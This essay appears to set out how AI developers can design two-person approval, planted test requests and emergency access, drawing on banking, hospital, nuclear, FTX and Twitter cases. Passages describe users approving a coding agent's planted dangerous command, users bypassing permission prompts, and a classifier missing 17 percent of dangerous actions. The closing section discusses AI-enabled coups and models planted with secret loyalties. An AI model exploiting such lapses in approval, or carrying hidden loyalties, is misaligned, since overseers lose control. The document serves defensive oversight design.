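After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. One fault can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. People may also shirk when they expect others to do the work, or take more risks because they feel better protected.

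Shirking alone can cancel the benefit of a second approver. Suppose one approver working alone misses 10 percent of bad requests. Two equally careful approvers who make their errors independently would both miss only 1 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and now misses 32 percent, together they miss

0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10,

which is no better than one careful person. If each misses 40 percent, together they miss 16 percent, and the developer would have been safer with one approver. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal model of this problem, has every member of a team make less effort whenever someone joins. The larger team is more reliable only if a small drop in effort saves each person enough work that they don't relax much further.

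In April 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot was there partly to confirm the first pilot's identification. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) reports that he could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

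*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, and shirking made that worse. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way. Bunn argues in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, and says Sagan agrees, that these arguments show the number of guards needs careful thought, but not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same is true of approvers, so a developer has to measure how well they check.

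### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment that sent out about $894 million by mistake. In findings issued in February 2021, the trial judge described what each of them had believed.

Citibank handled loan payments from the cosmetics company Revlon to its lenders. On August 11 the bank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and direct the principal (the sum still owed) into an internal "wash account" so it never left the bank.

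Citibank's rule required a maker, a checker and a final approver. The maker, a contractor, entered the payment. According to the manual, he should have set three fields to the wash account, but he set only the one labeled "principal", believing this was enough. The checker, another contractor, believed the same. He emailed a Citibank manager for final approval, noting that the principal was set to wash. The manager shared their belief and replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

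The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with an option to continue, but it did not show the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning looked normal, and one of the contractors clicked yes. The bank discovered the mistake the next day.

Recovering the money took more than two years. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of fund managers refused to return more than $500 million. The trial judge ruled that they could keep it. The Second Circuit appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022 in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). By that December, Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's case page for *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

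If each of the three people had an independent 5 percent chance of misunderstanding the fields, all three would misunderstand them about once in 8,000 times. But people who work with the same software and the same colleagues tend to learn the same wrong things. Nothing suggests that the manager ignored the request. He answered the question of where the principal was going, but he repeated what he had read in the email. If he had needed to enter the total about to leave the bank, he would have had to look up a number that was more than 100 times too large.

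### What hospitals have measured

Medicine has the best measurements of whether a second check catches errors, because many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs and researchers can watch them and count mistakes. For *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) searched five databases and found 13 relevant studies, three of which they rated as good quality. One of these three associated double-checking with fewer errors, one found no significant association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. In the studies that measured compliance, nurses made the required checks for 52 to 97 percent of doses. None of the studies investigated whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

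Some evidence supports double-checking. In a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56 percent lower when nurses double-checked. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older trial in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, though the trial's researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33 percent of the pairs told to double-check caught a planted wrong dose, compared with 9 percent of the others. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, the drug in the double-check group.

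Koyama and colleagues also found that only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated *independent* from *primed* checks. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what she should find, and the second may then see what she expects. The Citibank manager's check was primed in this sense.

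A later study measured the difference on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. Hospital policy explained in detail, with a flow chart, that the two nurses must check independently. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a second nurse, only 36, or 1 percent, got an independent check. Another 92.5 percent got a primed check, and 6.5 percent got an incomplete check or none.

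| Hospital policy | Errors per 100 doses with a second check | Errors per 100 doses without a complete second check |
|---|---|---|
| Second check mandatory | 72 | 71 |
| Second check optional | 29 | 37 |

The error rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except in timing. They found no significant benefit from mandatory checks. After adjusting for differences among nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error with a check were 0.89 times the odds without one. The 95 percent interval was 0.65 to 1.21, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

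Where checks were optional, the ratio was 0.71 (interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for these checks, so a plausible explanation is that people check better when one of them has a real doubt. Nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

The mandatory checks took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital. Most of that time went on a form of checking that brought no measurable benefit. But the study included too few independent checks to show whether they work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, makes a similar point about the earlier review. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* cites a shortage of good studies and recommends using independent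 checks judiciously.

Checkers can also look at the right item and miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that staff could have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error and did not notice it.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists reasons nurses skip or shorten a check: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. An engineer who reviews code between meetings faces much the same conditions, although she can postpone the review until she has uninterrupted time.

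### How often people approve an agent's requests

The closest evidence from an AI developer comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so the rise does not show that people became less careful.

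When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, however, users rejected 39 percent of plans. A plan gives the user something to disagree with, whereas a prompt to approve one command often comes in the middle of a task the user has already decided on.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one ordinary prompt was replaced by the text of a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were part of a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

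These people were approving the work of their own agent, so this was not a two-person rule. They also had no real project to lose and may have guessed that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because about six in seven people approved a command that was meant to be obvious.

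### Sending people fewer requests

Approvers with fewer requests have more time for each one, which is a major reason to keep the list of operations that need approval short. Anthropic's tool reduces approval prompts by sorting actions by what they can do. The agent can read and search files without asking, and it can also edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later. All other actions go to a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is dangerous.

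A developer could put a similar filter in front of its human approvers to return requests that lack a reason or name an unlisted destination. The filter should not approve anything on the two-person list. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, often because it treated a loosely related instruction as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

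People who receive too many prompts also find ways to stop them. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission prompts altogether. An AI developer should track requests for standing exemptions from its own approval system. If they keep increasing, the list of operations that need approval is probably too long or the approvals are too slow.

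A daily cap limits how many requests one approver can handle. With five approvers and a cap of six each, the team can process 30 requests a day, more than the 20 it expects. If two approvers are away, the limit falls to 18, two short of the expected load. The system must hold the excess requests or send them to a trained reserve, because if it let them through unreviewed, someone could avoid review by flooding the queue. The cap of six is a guess, and a team that reviews long changes to reward code may need a lower one.

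### Asking a question that needs evidence

A button labeled "approve" requires the approver to decide only whether she objects. A better screen requires her to answer a question that she can answer only by looking at the evidence, not by reading the requester's message.

| Request | Question for the approver | Where she finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Export weights to a partner | Which data center does the contract name? | The signed contract |
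| Raise a network limit | How long would a full copy of the weights take at the new limit? | The file size and the proposed limit |
| Change reward code | Which of these two sample answers will now score higher? | The new code |
| Give someone access to an unfiltered model | Which current project needs it, and when does it end? | The project register |

The system can then compare her answer with the request. If the contract names a data center in Virginia and the request names one in Ohio, the export stops even if she missed the difference. The questions need to vary, because approvers will soon learn to copy a field that is always in the same place.

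Software can also enforce the independence that the Sydney hospital's written policy failed to produce. For a code change, the system can hide the requester's summary until the approver has read the code and saved one sentence on what it does, then show the two descriptions side by side. This takes longer, and the approver may lack context that the summary would have provided, so a developer might reserve it for reward code and the approval system itself. No hospital study tested this method on software, but it targets the lack of independence that the Sydney observers saw on more than nine doses in ten.

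Even a good question does not remove a misunderstanding that everyone shares. The three people at Citibank could have given what they believed was the correct answer to a question about the wash account and still sent the money. Approvers should therefore be asked about the result, such as how much money will leave and where it will go, which they can check without understanding how the software works.

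### Planting false requests

The most direct way to find out whether approvers check requests is to send them some they ought to refuse. If the developer planted one for every 50 of its 5,000 real requests a year, approvers would spend about 25 hours in total on the 100 planted ones. Each of the five approvers would see about 20 of them a year, compared with perhaps one real bad request. Planted requests may improve checking as well as measure it, because an approver who expects a bad request every few weeks has more reason to read each one.

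A small team outside the group of approvers should write the planted requests. Each needs a flaw that a careful person could find from the information on the screen, such as a destination missing from the contract or a change to reward code that does the opposite of its description. The operation must be harmless even if somebody approves it. Anthropic's study achieved this by changing only the text of the prompt. A developer's export service can refuse to run any request whose number is on a separate list of planted requests.

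That list also guards against an insider who, after a real request is refused, claims it was only a test. If the testing team gives a sealed copy to someone outside the team beforehand, nobody can add a real request to the list later.

When an approver misses a planted request, the developer should tell them soon and in private, and show them what they could have noticed. A manager who punishes every miss will encourage approvers to warn one another or to refuse anything unusual. The developer should also count refusals of legitimate requests, since an approver who refuses everything would score perfectly on the planted ones.

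Testing whether staff catch errors can give a different picture from auditing whether they follow the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulation with eight planted errors and hazards. They caught or avoided a median of six, but performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check. An auditor would have needed both measures to see that staff typically handled most of the planted problems while skipping most of the double-check.

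### How much 20 planted requests can tell

Suppose approvers catch 14 of 20 planted requests. The catch rate is 14/20, or 70 percent, but a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. A common method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. With a measured rate p, n tests, and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

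For p = 0.7 and n = 20, this becomes

(0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192,

or about 48 to 85 percent. To see where the lower end comes from, imagine that the true rate is 48 percent. Approvers would then catch 9.6 of 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Fourteen catches would be almost two standard deviations above average, which is about as lucky a result as the method allows for.

| Planted requests caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
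|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

Approvers with a perfect score on 20 tests could therefore still be missing about one bad request in six. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a remedy worked. Approvers might catch 14 of 20 test requests before the developer introduces a new screen and 18 of 20 afterwards. Even if the screen made no difference and the 32 catches were split between the two periods at random, an improvement at least that large would appear about 12 percent of the time.

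Managers also should not use 20 tests to rank individuals. If all five approvers catch 70 percent of tests in the long run, there is still a 45 percent chance that at least one of them will catch 11 or fewer of the 20 through bad luck. The developer learns more by pooling the results, and after a year or two it can compare requests from early and late in an approver's day to see whether the cap is low enough.

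The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the tests are independent, so the developer would learn less from 20 copies of the same trick than from 20 different ones. It also does not account for a real attacker who hides a flaw better than the testing team did. A 70 percent catch rate on wrong destinations is almost no evidence of the catch rate on backdoors in training code, which the developer needs to test separately.

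### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Many approval systems report the share of requests that approvers accept, because it is easy to count. Suppose that 5 of the 5,000 requests in a year are bad, and that approvers refuse 2 percent of the good ones over missing details. Approvers who catch every bad request will approve

4,995 × 0.98 ≈ 4,895,

or 97.9 percent. Approvers who catch none will also approve the five bad ones, for a total of 4,900, or 98.0 percent. The best and worst possible approvers differ by a tenth of a percentage point, which is far smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year.

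Anthropic's 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe, but the planted command showed that people were not reading them. A low approval rate would not prove much either, because approvers can send back many requests over spelling and formatting and still miss a theft.

Records of how approvers work are somewhat more useful. An approver who accepts a 400-line change four seconds after opening it has not read it, although an approval after an hour may only mean that the page was left open. Questions to the requester are better evidence of review, particularly if the answers lead to changes. A developer can use these records to decide which approvers should receive more planted test requests, such as those who have not asked a question in months.

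## Emergency access without the usual approval

Some operations cannot wait for careful approval. A bad update may take down a user-facing service while the approvers are asleep or unreachable. *The Australian PCEHR system* (2017) proposed that a senior "super user" authorize every log-in to Australia's national health records, but conceded that if all the super users were absent, other staff could not do even routine work.

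The approval system can also break. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes an update that makes the system wrongly refuse requests on a large scale. Engineers then need a way around the system to repair it.

NIST has become less permissive about emergency exceptions to dual authorization. An earlier wording of its control, reproduced in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, exempted cases where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. NIST now only asks organizations to consider the risk in those cases. STIG Viewer's *V-32204* (2012), a database security requirement, attributes the exemption to the possible delay in getting a second approval. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which operations can't be delayed for that approval.

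### Keeping a second person in an emergency

Break-glass access can still require two people. If the approval software fails while people are available, two of them can approve the action another way.

Oracle A-Team's *OCI Breakglass Part Five* describes a method of emergency access for customers of Oracle's cloud. One person holds the password to an encrypted store, a second holds the password to the emergency key inside it, and a third manages the computer that hosts the store. All three must act together to use the key, and they replace it afterwards. Oracle's engineers admit the method is less convenient than an automated one.

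Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that a second person's approval can serve as the emergency procedure. An engineer could bypass the slower steps of code review with one colleague's agreement, which speeds up the response without giving anyone broad power to act alone. This gives less protection than a full review, but much more than no approval. A developer then needs single-person access only when an operation cannot wait and no colleague responds.

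### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a faulty update stops a developer's public service at 3 a.m. The engineer on duty asks to restore the previous version. The system calls both on-call approvers and waits ten minutes. If neither answers, it offers her emergency access.

Few people should be eligible for emergency access. Barrett and colleagues would generally limit it to site reliability engineers, the staff responsible for keeping services running. For the emergency route around Google's network controls, they also require the engineer to be in a "panic room", a location with extra physical security, so someone who stole an engineer's password would also have to get into the room.

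Emergency access should unlock only what the emergency requires. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design for health records in which the system issues a signed token that limits what the user may see and for how long. An engineer's token could similarly let her return one named service to its previous version and do nothing else. Oracle A-Team's *Securing OCI Break Glass Access* recommends a dedicated emergency account, without broad administrative privileges, for use only when normal access fails.

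As soon as the system issues the token, it should alert the security team and keep calling the two approvers. The alarm must not depend on the system that has failed. Anyone the alarm reaches should be able to cancel the token.

An hour should be long enough to return a service to its previous version. If the engineer needs longer, someone else will probably be awake by then to approve an extension. Oracle A-Team's cloud guidance includes removing the emergency identity and its key when the event ends.

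Someone then has to review each use of emergency access. Google usually leaves this to teams, which might review the past week's uses at their weekly meeting. According to Barrett and colleagues, teammates can notice when a colleague keeps using emergency access to reach something the colleague probably doesn't need. A central team looks for intruders, who may leave only one or two odd traces in each team's records. A week is too long to wait for systems near model weights, so an AI developer should have a teammate and a security employee finish the review within one working day. An overdue review should go automatically to the head of security.

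The reviewers need a record of the exact commands the engineer ran. If she opens a general-purpose session, the log may show only that she opened it. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record such sessions. When no prepared command fits the emergency, they suggest having her connect through a monitored machine that limits which systems she can reach and has no internet access.

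Finally, staff have to rehearse emergency access, and Barrett and colleagues want the teams responsible for production to test the mechanism regularly. In a useful drill, staff would switch off the approval system in a test environment, tell both approvers not to answer, and check that the service recovers, the alarm reaches someone, and the token expires on time.

### How hospitals made the exception routine

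Many hospital record systems grant access by role, so a nurse can open the records her job normally requires. Because patients' needs don't always follow the expected pattern, hospitals also let employees open records their role doesn't cover, and the system logs the access for later review. Norwegian hospitals call this self-authorization.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital system that allowed emergency access without the usual approval. It found that staff used this access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was too large, and the reasons recorded in it too uninformative, to audit properly. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) cites figures from a Norwegian study, probably the same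 one. About 45 percent of users had authorized themselves, and they had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

Most of these employees probably had a good reason, and the role rules fitted their work badly. But frequent legitimate use makes abuse harder to detect. If staff make 50,000 proper overrides and 50 improper ones, a reviewer who checks 500 at random has only about a 39 percent chance of seeing an improper one, and may not recognize it.

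Government News, citing a national audit, reported that emergency overrides in My Health Record, as the Australian system is now called, rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The national audit office (ANAO) notes that the system became opt-out in 2019, so some of the increase may reflect a larger number of records.

According to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *Appendix A Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations* (2020), only 8.2 percent of uses of the emergency access function involved a record whose owner had applied access controls. In the rest, the patient had set no restrictions, so ordinary access should have been enough. Government News described the 8.2 percent as the uses that were "as intended", which goes further than the agency's figure, because a doctor might have used the function in a real emergency without knowing whether the patient had restricted the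 record.

Later review was also weak. OAIC's *Handling of personal information*, the privacy regulator's assessment of 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies, found that fewer than 13 percent reviewed their access logs. Five percent gave no authorized reason for their emergency access. These are small organizations. An AI developer has the resources for better review, but only if the number of records stays low. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million access records of all kinds in one week. Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,670 full-time reviewers.

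Software can reduce that work. *Explanation-Based Auditing* proposes using software to find a reason for each access, so that people review only the ones it can't explain. Google asks staff for a structured reason, such as a ticket number, that a program can check. An AI developer could require an incident number and have the system confirm that the incident is open and concerns the service the engineer wants to reach.

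It also helps to use break-the-glass controls sparingly. *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025) reports that the American Medical Association objects to hospitals putting these controls on the records of every employee who is also a patient. The association represents physicians, who have to do the extra work, but its advice to protect only the employees who ask would also make each use easier to notice.

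Barrett and colleagues treat frequent emergency access as a sign that the normal tools lack something. If engineers use emergency access every week to restart the same server, the developer should give them an approved restart command. It should also close old exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic planned to better track whether it resolved exceptions to its security controls on time.

### How often both approvers should fail to answer

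A developer can calculate how much emergency use to expect. Suppose either of two on-call approvers can approve an urgent request, and each answers within ten minutes 95 percent of the time. If their absences are independent, the chance that neither answers is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25 percent, which is one urgent request in 400. A developer with 200 urgent requests a year would need single-person access about once every two years. If the assumptions hold, three or more uses in one year would happen only about 1.4 percent of the time, so three uses are reason enough to investigate.

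The calling records can help identify the cause.

| What the records show | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer accounts for most uses, often at hours when approvers are hard to reach | Abuse, or a task that lacks a proper tool | Examine each use, and build the tool if the need is real |
| One approver misses far more than 5 percent of calls | Poor staffing | Change the shifts or the person |
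| Both approvers miss the same calls | Correlated absence | Use people in different places and on different phone networks |

Two approvers are much more likely to be unreachable at the same time if one event can affect both. If a phone outage, company party or similar event makes both unreachable 1 percent of the time, and each misses 5 percent of calls overall, both will miss about 1.2 percent of requests, or one in 86. Adding a third approver who is exposed to the same event lowers that rate only to about 1 percent. A third approver in another country who uses a different phone company would help more.

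Two people have to be on call at every hour of the year, so the developer needs ten trained approvers if nobody serves more than one week in five. Requiring approval from both people on call would be much less reliable than accepting it from either one, because at least one of them would fail to answer nearly 10 percent of the time. Only operations that can wait should therefore require several approvals.

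### One person to stop, two to restart

One person should always be able to stop a training run, withdraw a model from public service or close the network link to the weights without contacting anyone first. Restarting the run, returning the model to service or reopening the link should require two people.

The reason is the difference in how much harm a mistake does. A training run on 50,000 chips, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, costs $100,000 an hour. If the run saves a checkpoint every half hour, a needless stop loses 15 minutes of work on average. If investigating and restarting takes another 45 minutes, the total loss is about $100,000. That is a lot of money, but the run can continue from the checkpoint.

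Waiting for permission to stop an operation can allow irreversible damage. Someone could copy the one-terabyte model in the earlier example over a fast connection in about 13 minutes, and an engineer who sees that transfer should not have to wait ten minutes for a colleague to wake up and approve stopping it.

Restarting a run is different because the main loss from waiting is usually computing time. The person who wants to restart it may also be under pressure to meet a deadline. A second person can ask what caused the stop and whether anyone has fixed the problem.

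One objection is that stopping can itself be sabotage. An insider could halt a run the night before an important result or withdraw a model that customers depend on, and so could a thief with one stolen account. Barrett and colleagues describe a related case, in which an automated account has broad access to a company's web servers. Anyone who takes over that account can stop the servers permanently or start a different program in their place.

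Much of this danger comes from giving the stop command too much power. The command should pause a run and keep its checkpoints, but it should not be able to delete data or start another program. Withdrawing a model should normally switch users to an earlier version from a list that two people have already approved. Without that list, a saboteur could choose a version with a known flaw. Two people should also be able to suspend the stopping rights of someone who repeatedly stops runs or withdraws models without a good reason, without affecting anyone else's rights.

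Under these limits, a saboteur could still cause an interruption of perhaps an hour, under their own name or the name on a stolen account. For a training run, that is a reasonable risk to accept for the ability to stop it quickly. The objection is stronger for a service that a hospital relies on for urgent decisions, because even a short interruption could injure someone. If no earlier version can take over, the developer and the hospital should agree on a fallback before the hospital starts relying on the service.

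One person's right to stop things does not extend to safety filters or log collectors, since switching those off loosens a safeguard.

### Operations with no emergency path

Single-person access makes sense only if waiting would do serious harm and the developer could repair the damage from a misuse. Exporting model weights meets neither condition. It is hard to think of an emergency that requires one person to send weights out within the hour, and a developer who discovers a theft in the next morning's review cannot recover the stolen copy.

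A fire or flood at a data center is probably the strongest case for emergency access without the usual approval. The developer can prepare for it by keeping an encrypted copy of the data at another site, with a quorum controlling the key. If the first site is destroyed, the developer still has the copy and can wait for the quorum before decrypting it.

| Operation | What happens in an emergency |
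|---|---|
| Stop a training run, withdraw a model, close the link around the weights | One person acts at once |
| Restart the run, restore the model, reopen the link | Two people, however long that takes |
| Return a broken service to its previous version | One person, if neither on-call approver answers |
| Repair the approval system | Two people, through a separate route |
| Export weights or raise the transfer limit around them | No exception |
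| Change the list of approvers or delete logs | No exception |

The limits in the last two rows must also cover indirect routes. An engineer repairing the approval system may be able to change its rules, so repair access should not allow anyone to release decryption keys or start an export. Exports should stay blocked until two other people have confirmed that the repaired system matches the reviewed version. Developers should appoint spare key holders in advance in case too many become unreachable. No one, including executives, should be able to lower the quorum during a crisis, because that power would give them a reason to declare one.

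## Whether the rules bind chief executives and founders

Almost everyone who enforces a developer's approval rules works for its chief executive. Suppose he wants to copy the model's weights to an investor's data center, and the approver refuses. He could argue that the rule applies only to engineers, tell an administrator to exempt his account, or replace the approver with someone who will agree.

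Whether a two-person rule binds a chief executive depends on whether its wording covers executives, whether the system can reject their requests, and whether they can replace the people who refuse. Even if the wording and software are right, a chief executive may be able to get their way within a week by dismissing those people.

### What developers have published

No major AI developer appears to have published a two-person rule that explicitly covers or exempts its chief executive. Anthropic describes its rule for model weights as applying to employees, and OpenAI's 2024 post refers to staff. A chief executive is normally an employee, so both rules may well apply to him, but an administrator who received a request from him could not confirm this from either description. The omission is not evidence for or against an exemption.

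Executives do appear in these companies' policies as decision makers. Under Anthropic's scaling policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework left such decisions to the company's leadership and allowed the board to reverse them. These provisions cover whether to release a model, not whether one of those executives could copy its weights alone.

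Proposed standards for reporting to regulators leave a similar gap. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report their use of multi-party authorization, along with rough counts of the employees and contractors who have each kind of access. They do not ask about executives separately. A regulator who learned that 40 people have access to weights would not know whether the chief executive is one of them, or whether he could add himself.

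A developer can fix the wording by stating that the rule covers everyone, including founders and directors, and that nobody may waive it for their own request. It can also give the chief executive's account no access to model weights and no role in the approval system, since chief executives rarely need either. The chief executive would then have to order someone else to act, which is much harder to prevent.

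### The nuclear rule stops below the president

The two missile officers who turn their keys are carrying out a decision that one person has already made. Pedersen blames Hollywood for the popular image of them carrying the weight of the world. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. He can ask military leaders for advice, but he does not need their agreement or Congress's, and neither can overrule him.

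The checks on the president's order mostly establish that it is genuine. He identifies himself with codes that he reportedly carries on a card. In a 2021 memorandum, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that he would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. He described himself as part of the "chain of communication", outside the chain of command. Officers have to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

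In late 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum recounts in Slate (2011) that the Air Force removed him from the class and told him he had no "need to know" the answer. After two years of appeals, Hering had to leave the service. A general later said that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to launch, which Hering denied. A second officer would not have resolved Hering's question, because the two could have checked the launch codes together but not the president's state of mind.

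Rosenbaum also repeats a report that James Schlesinger, President Nixon's defense secretary, was so worried about Nixon that he sent word down the chain of command to check with him before acting on any unusual orders from the president. If the report is accurate, Schlesinger improvised a second-person check on the president because the official procedure had none.

The main argument for leaving the president unchecked is speed. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Even critics of sole authority accept that he could not consult Congress during such an attack, but they argue that he would have time to do so before using nuclear weapons first. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict first use. According to the Council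 on Foreign Relations, reformers now focus on preventing an unwise first strike rather than an unauthorized launch.

The same distinction applies at an AI developer. If the developer copied the nuclear rule exactly, two engineers would confirm that the chief executive had ordered the export, then carry it out. That would stop an impostor or a rogue engineer, but not the chief executive. To restrain the chief executive, the developer has to let an approver refuse a genuine order because it is improper, a power the nuclear rule was never meant to give missile crews.

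### Engineers who follow the founder's orders

International Standard on Auditing 240, which covers fraud, requires financial auditors to assume that managers in any company may override controls that otherwise appear to work. Auditors must test for this even where they have no reason to distrust the managers, for example by examining accounting entries and unusual transactions. An AI developer's auditors could similarly examine every sensitive operation that an executive requested, instead of relying on a random sample to include some.

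FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. At the 2023 trial of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief technology officer, Gary Wang, testified that he and the engineering director, Nishad Singh, had changed the exchange's code at Bankman-Fried's direction. The change let Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also controlled, withdraw more than it had in its account. Alameda's credit limit eventually reached $65 billion. When customers rushed to withdraw their money, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and both engineers pleaded guilty.

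Requiring an author and a reviewer would not have prevented this, because two senior engineers took part in the change and both answered to the founder. An approver who answered to an active board might have objected, but John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that many of its companies had never held a board meeting.

FTX was unusually badly run, so the case is weak evidence of how often founders give such orders, but it is better evidence of how an override works. The people who could change the code did what Bankman-Fried asked, so he did not have to defeat any technical control himself.

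### The access order at Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and became its only director. Earlier that year, the company had agreed to tight controls on users' data in a settlement with the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency. According to the Sun Journal, the agency investigated allegations that Musk had ordered employees to give a group of outside writers "full access to everything".

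Two senior security employees, Andrew Sayler and Seth Wilson, later told investigators that they had declined to give one of the writers, Bari Weiss, direct access to Twitter's systems. Such access could have violated the FTC's order. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that they instead created what Wilson called a "safer alternative", which gave the writers details for their stories without any user information. According to the FTC, other employees used the systems on the writers' behalf. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in February 2024 that Twitter's new chief executive had directed employees to take actions that would have violated the order.

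The House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican majority was critical of Khan, alleged that the FTC had "weaponized its regulatory authority" against Twitter and Musk. It pointed out that Khan had demanded an immediate vote on the settlement only after Twitter announced that Musk intended to buy the company. The allegation is about the agency's motives, so it could be right even if the staff limited the access as they described.

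Twitter's staff had no independent board to appeal to, and Musk could have dismissed them, but they had a legal order that bound the company regardless of who owned it. The order's effect is hard to judge because the staff may have refused on professional grounds anyway. Their alternative also still gave the writers material to work with, so Musk might have reacted differently to a flat refusal. The account also comes from the regulator and the employees who refused.

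An approver at an AI developer could use the same tactic. If the chief executive wants to send weights to an investor, the approver can refuse the export and offer the investor supervised access to the running model, which may be all the investor needs.

### Whether executives should need a second person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most far-reaching argument for binding executives in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, which might let a small group, or even one person, take control of a country. Davidson and colleagues include the leaders of AI projects among those who might try. Among other risks, they worry about secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies for a model to serve a particular person. A leader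 who could change the training of a widely used model without independent review might plant one, and every system built on that model could inherit it.

No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI becoming far more capable and on institutions failing to respond. But part of the argument already applies to ordinary misconduct. Bankman-Fried needed engineers to change FTX's code, and they later testified against him. A founder whose AI agents can make the same kind of change does not need to involve an engineer, who might object.

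There are also less dramatic reasons to bind the chief executive. If he has an exemption, anyone who takes over his account or coerces him by threatening his family can use it too. A rule that covers him can also protect him from accusations he couldn't disprove, as joint control did for safe-deposit companies. And engineers who see their boss wait for an approval have less excuse to ask for exceptions.

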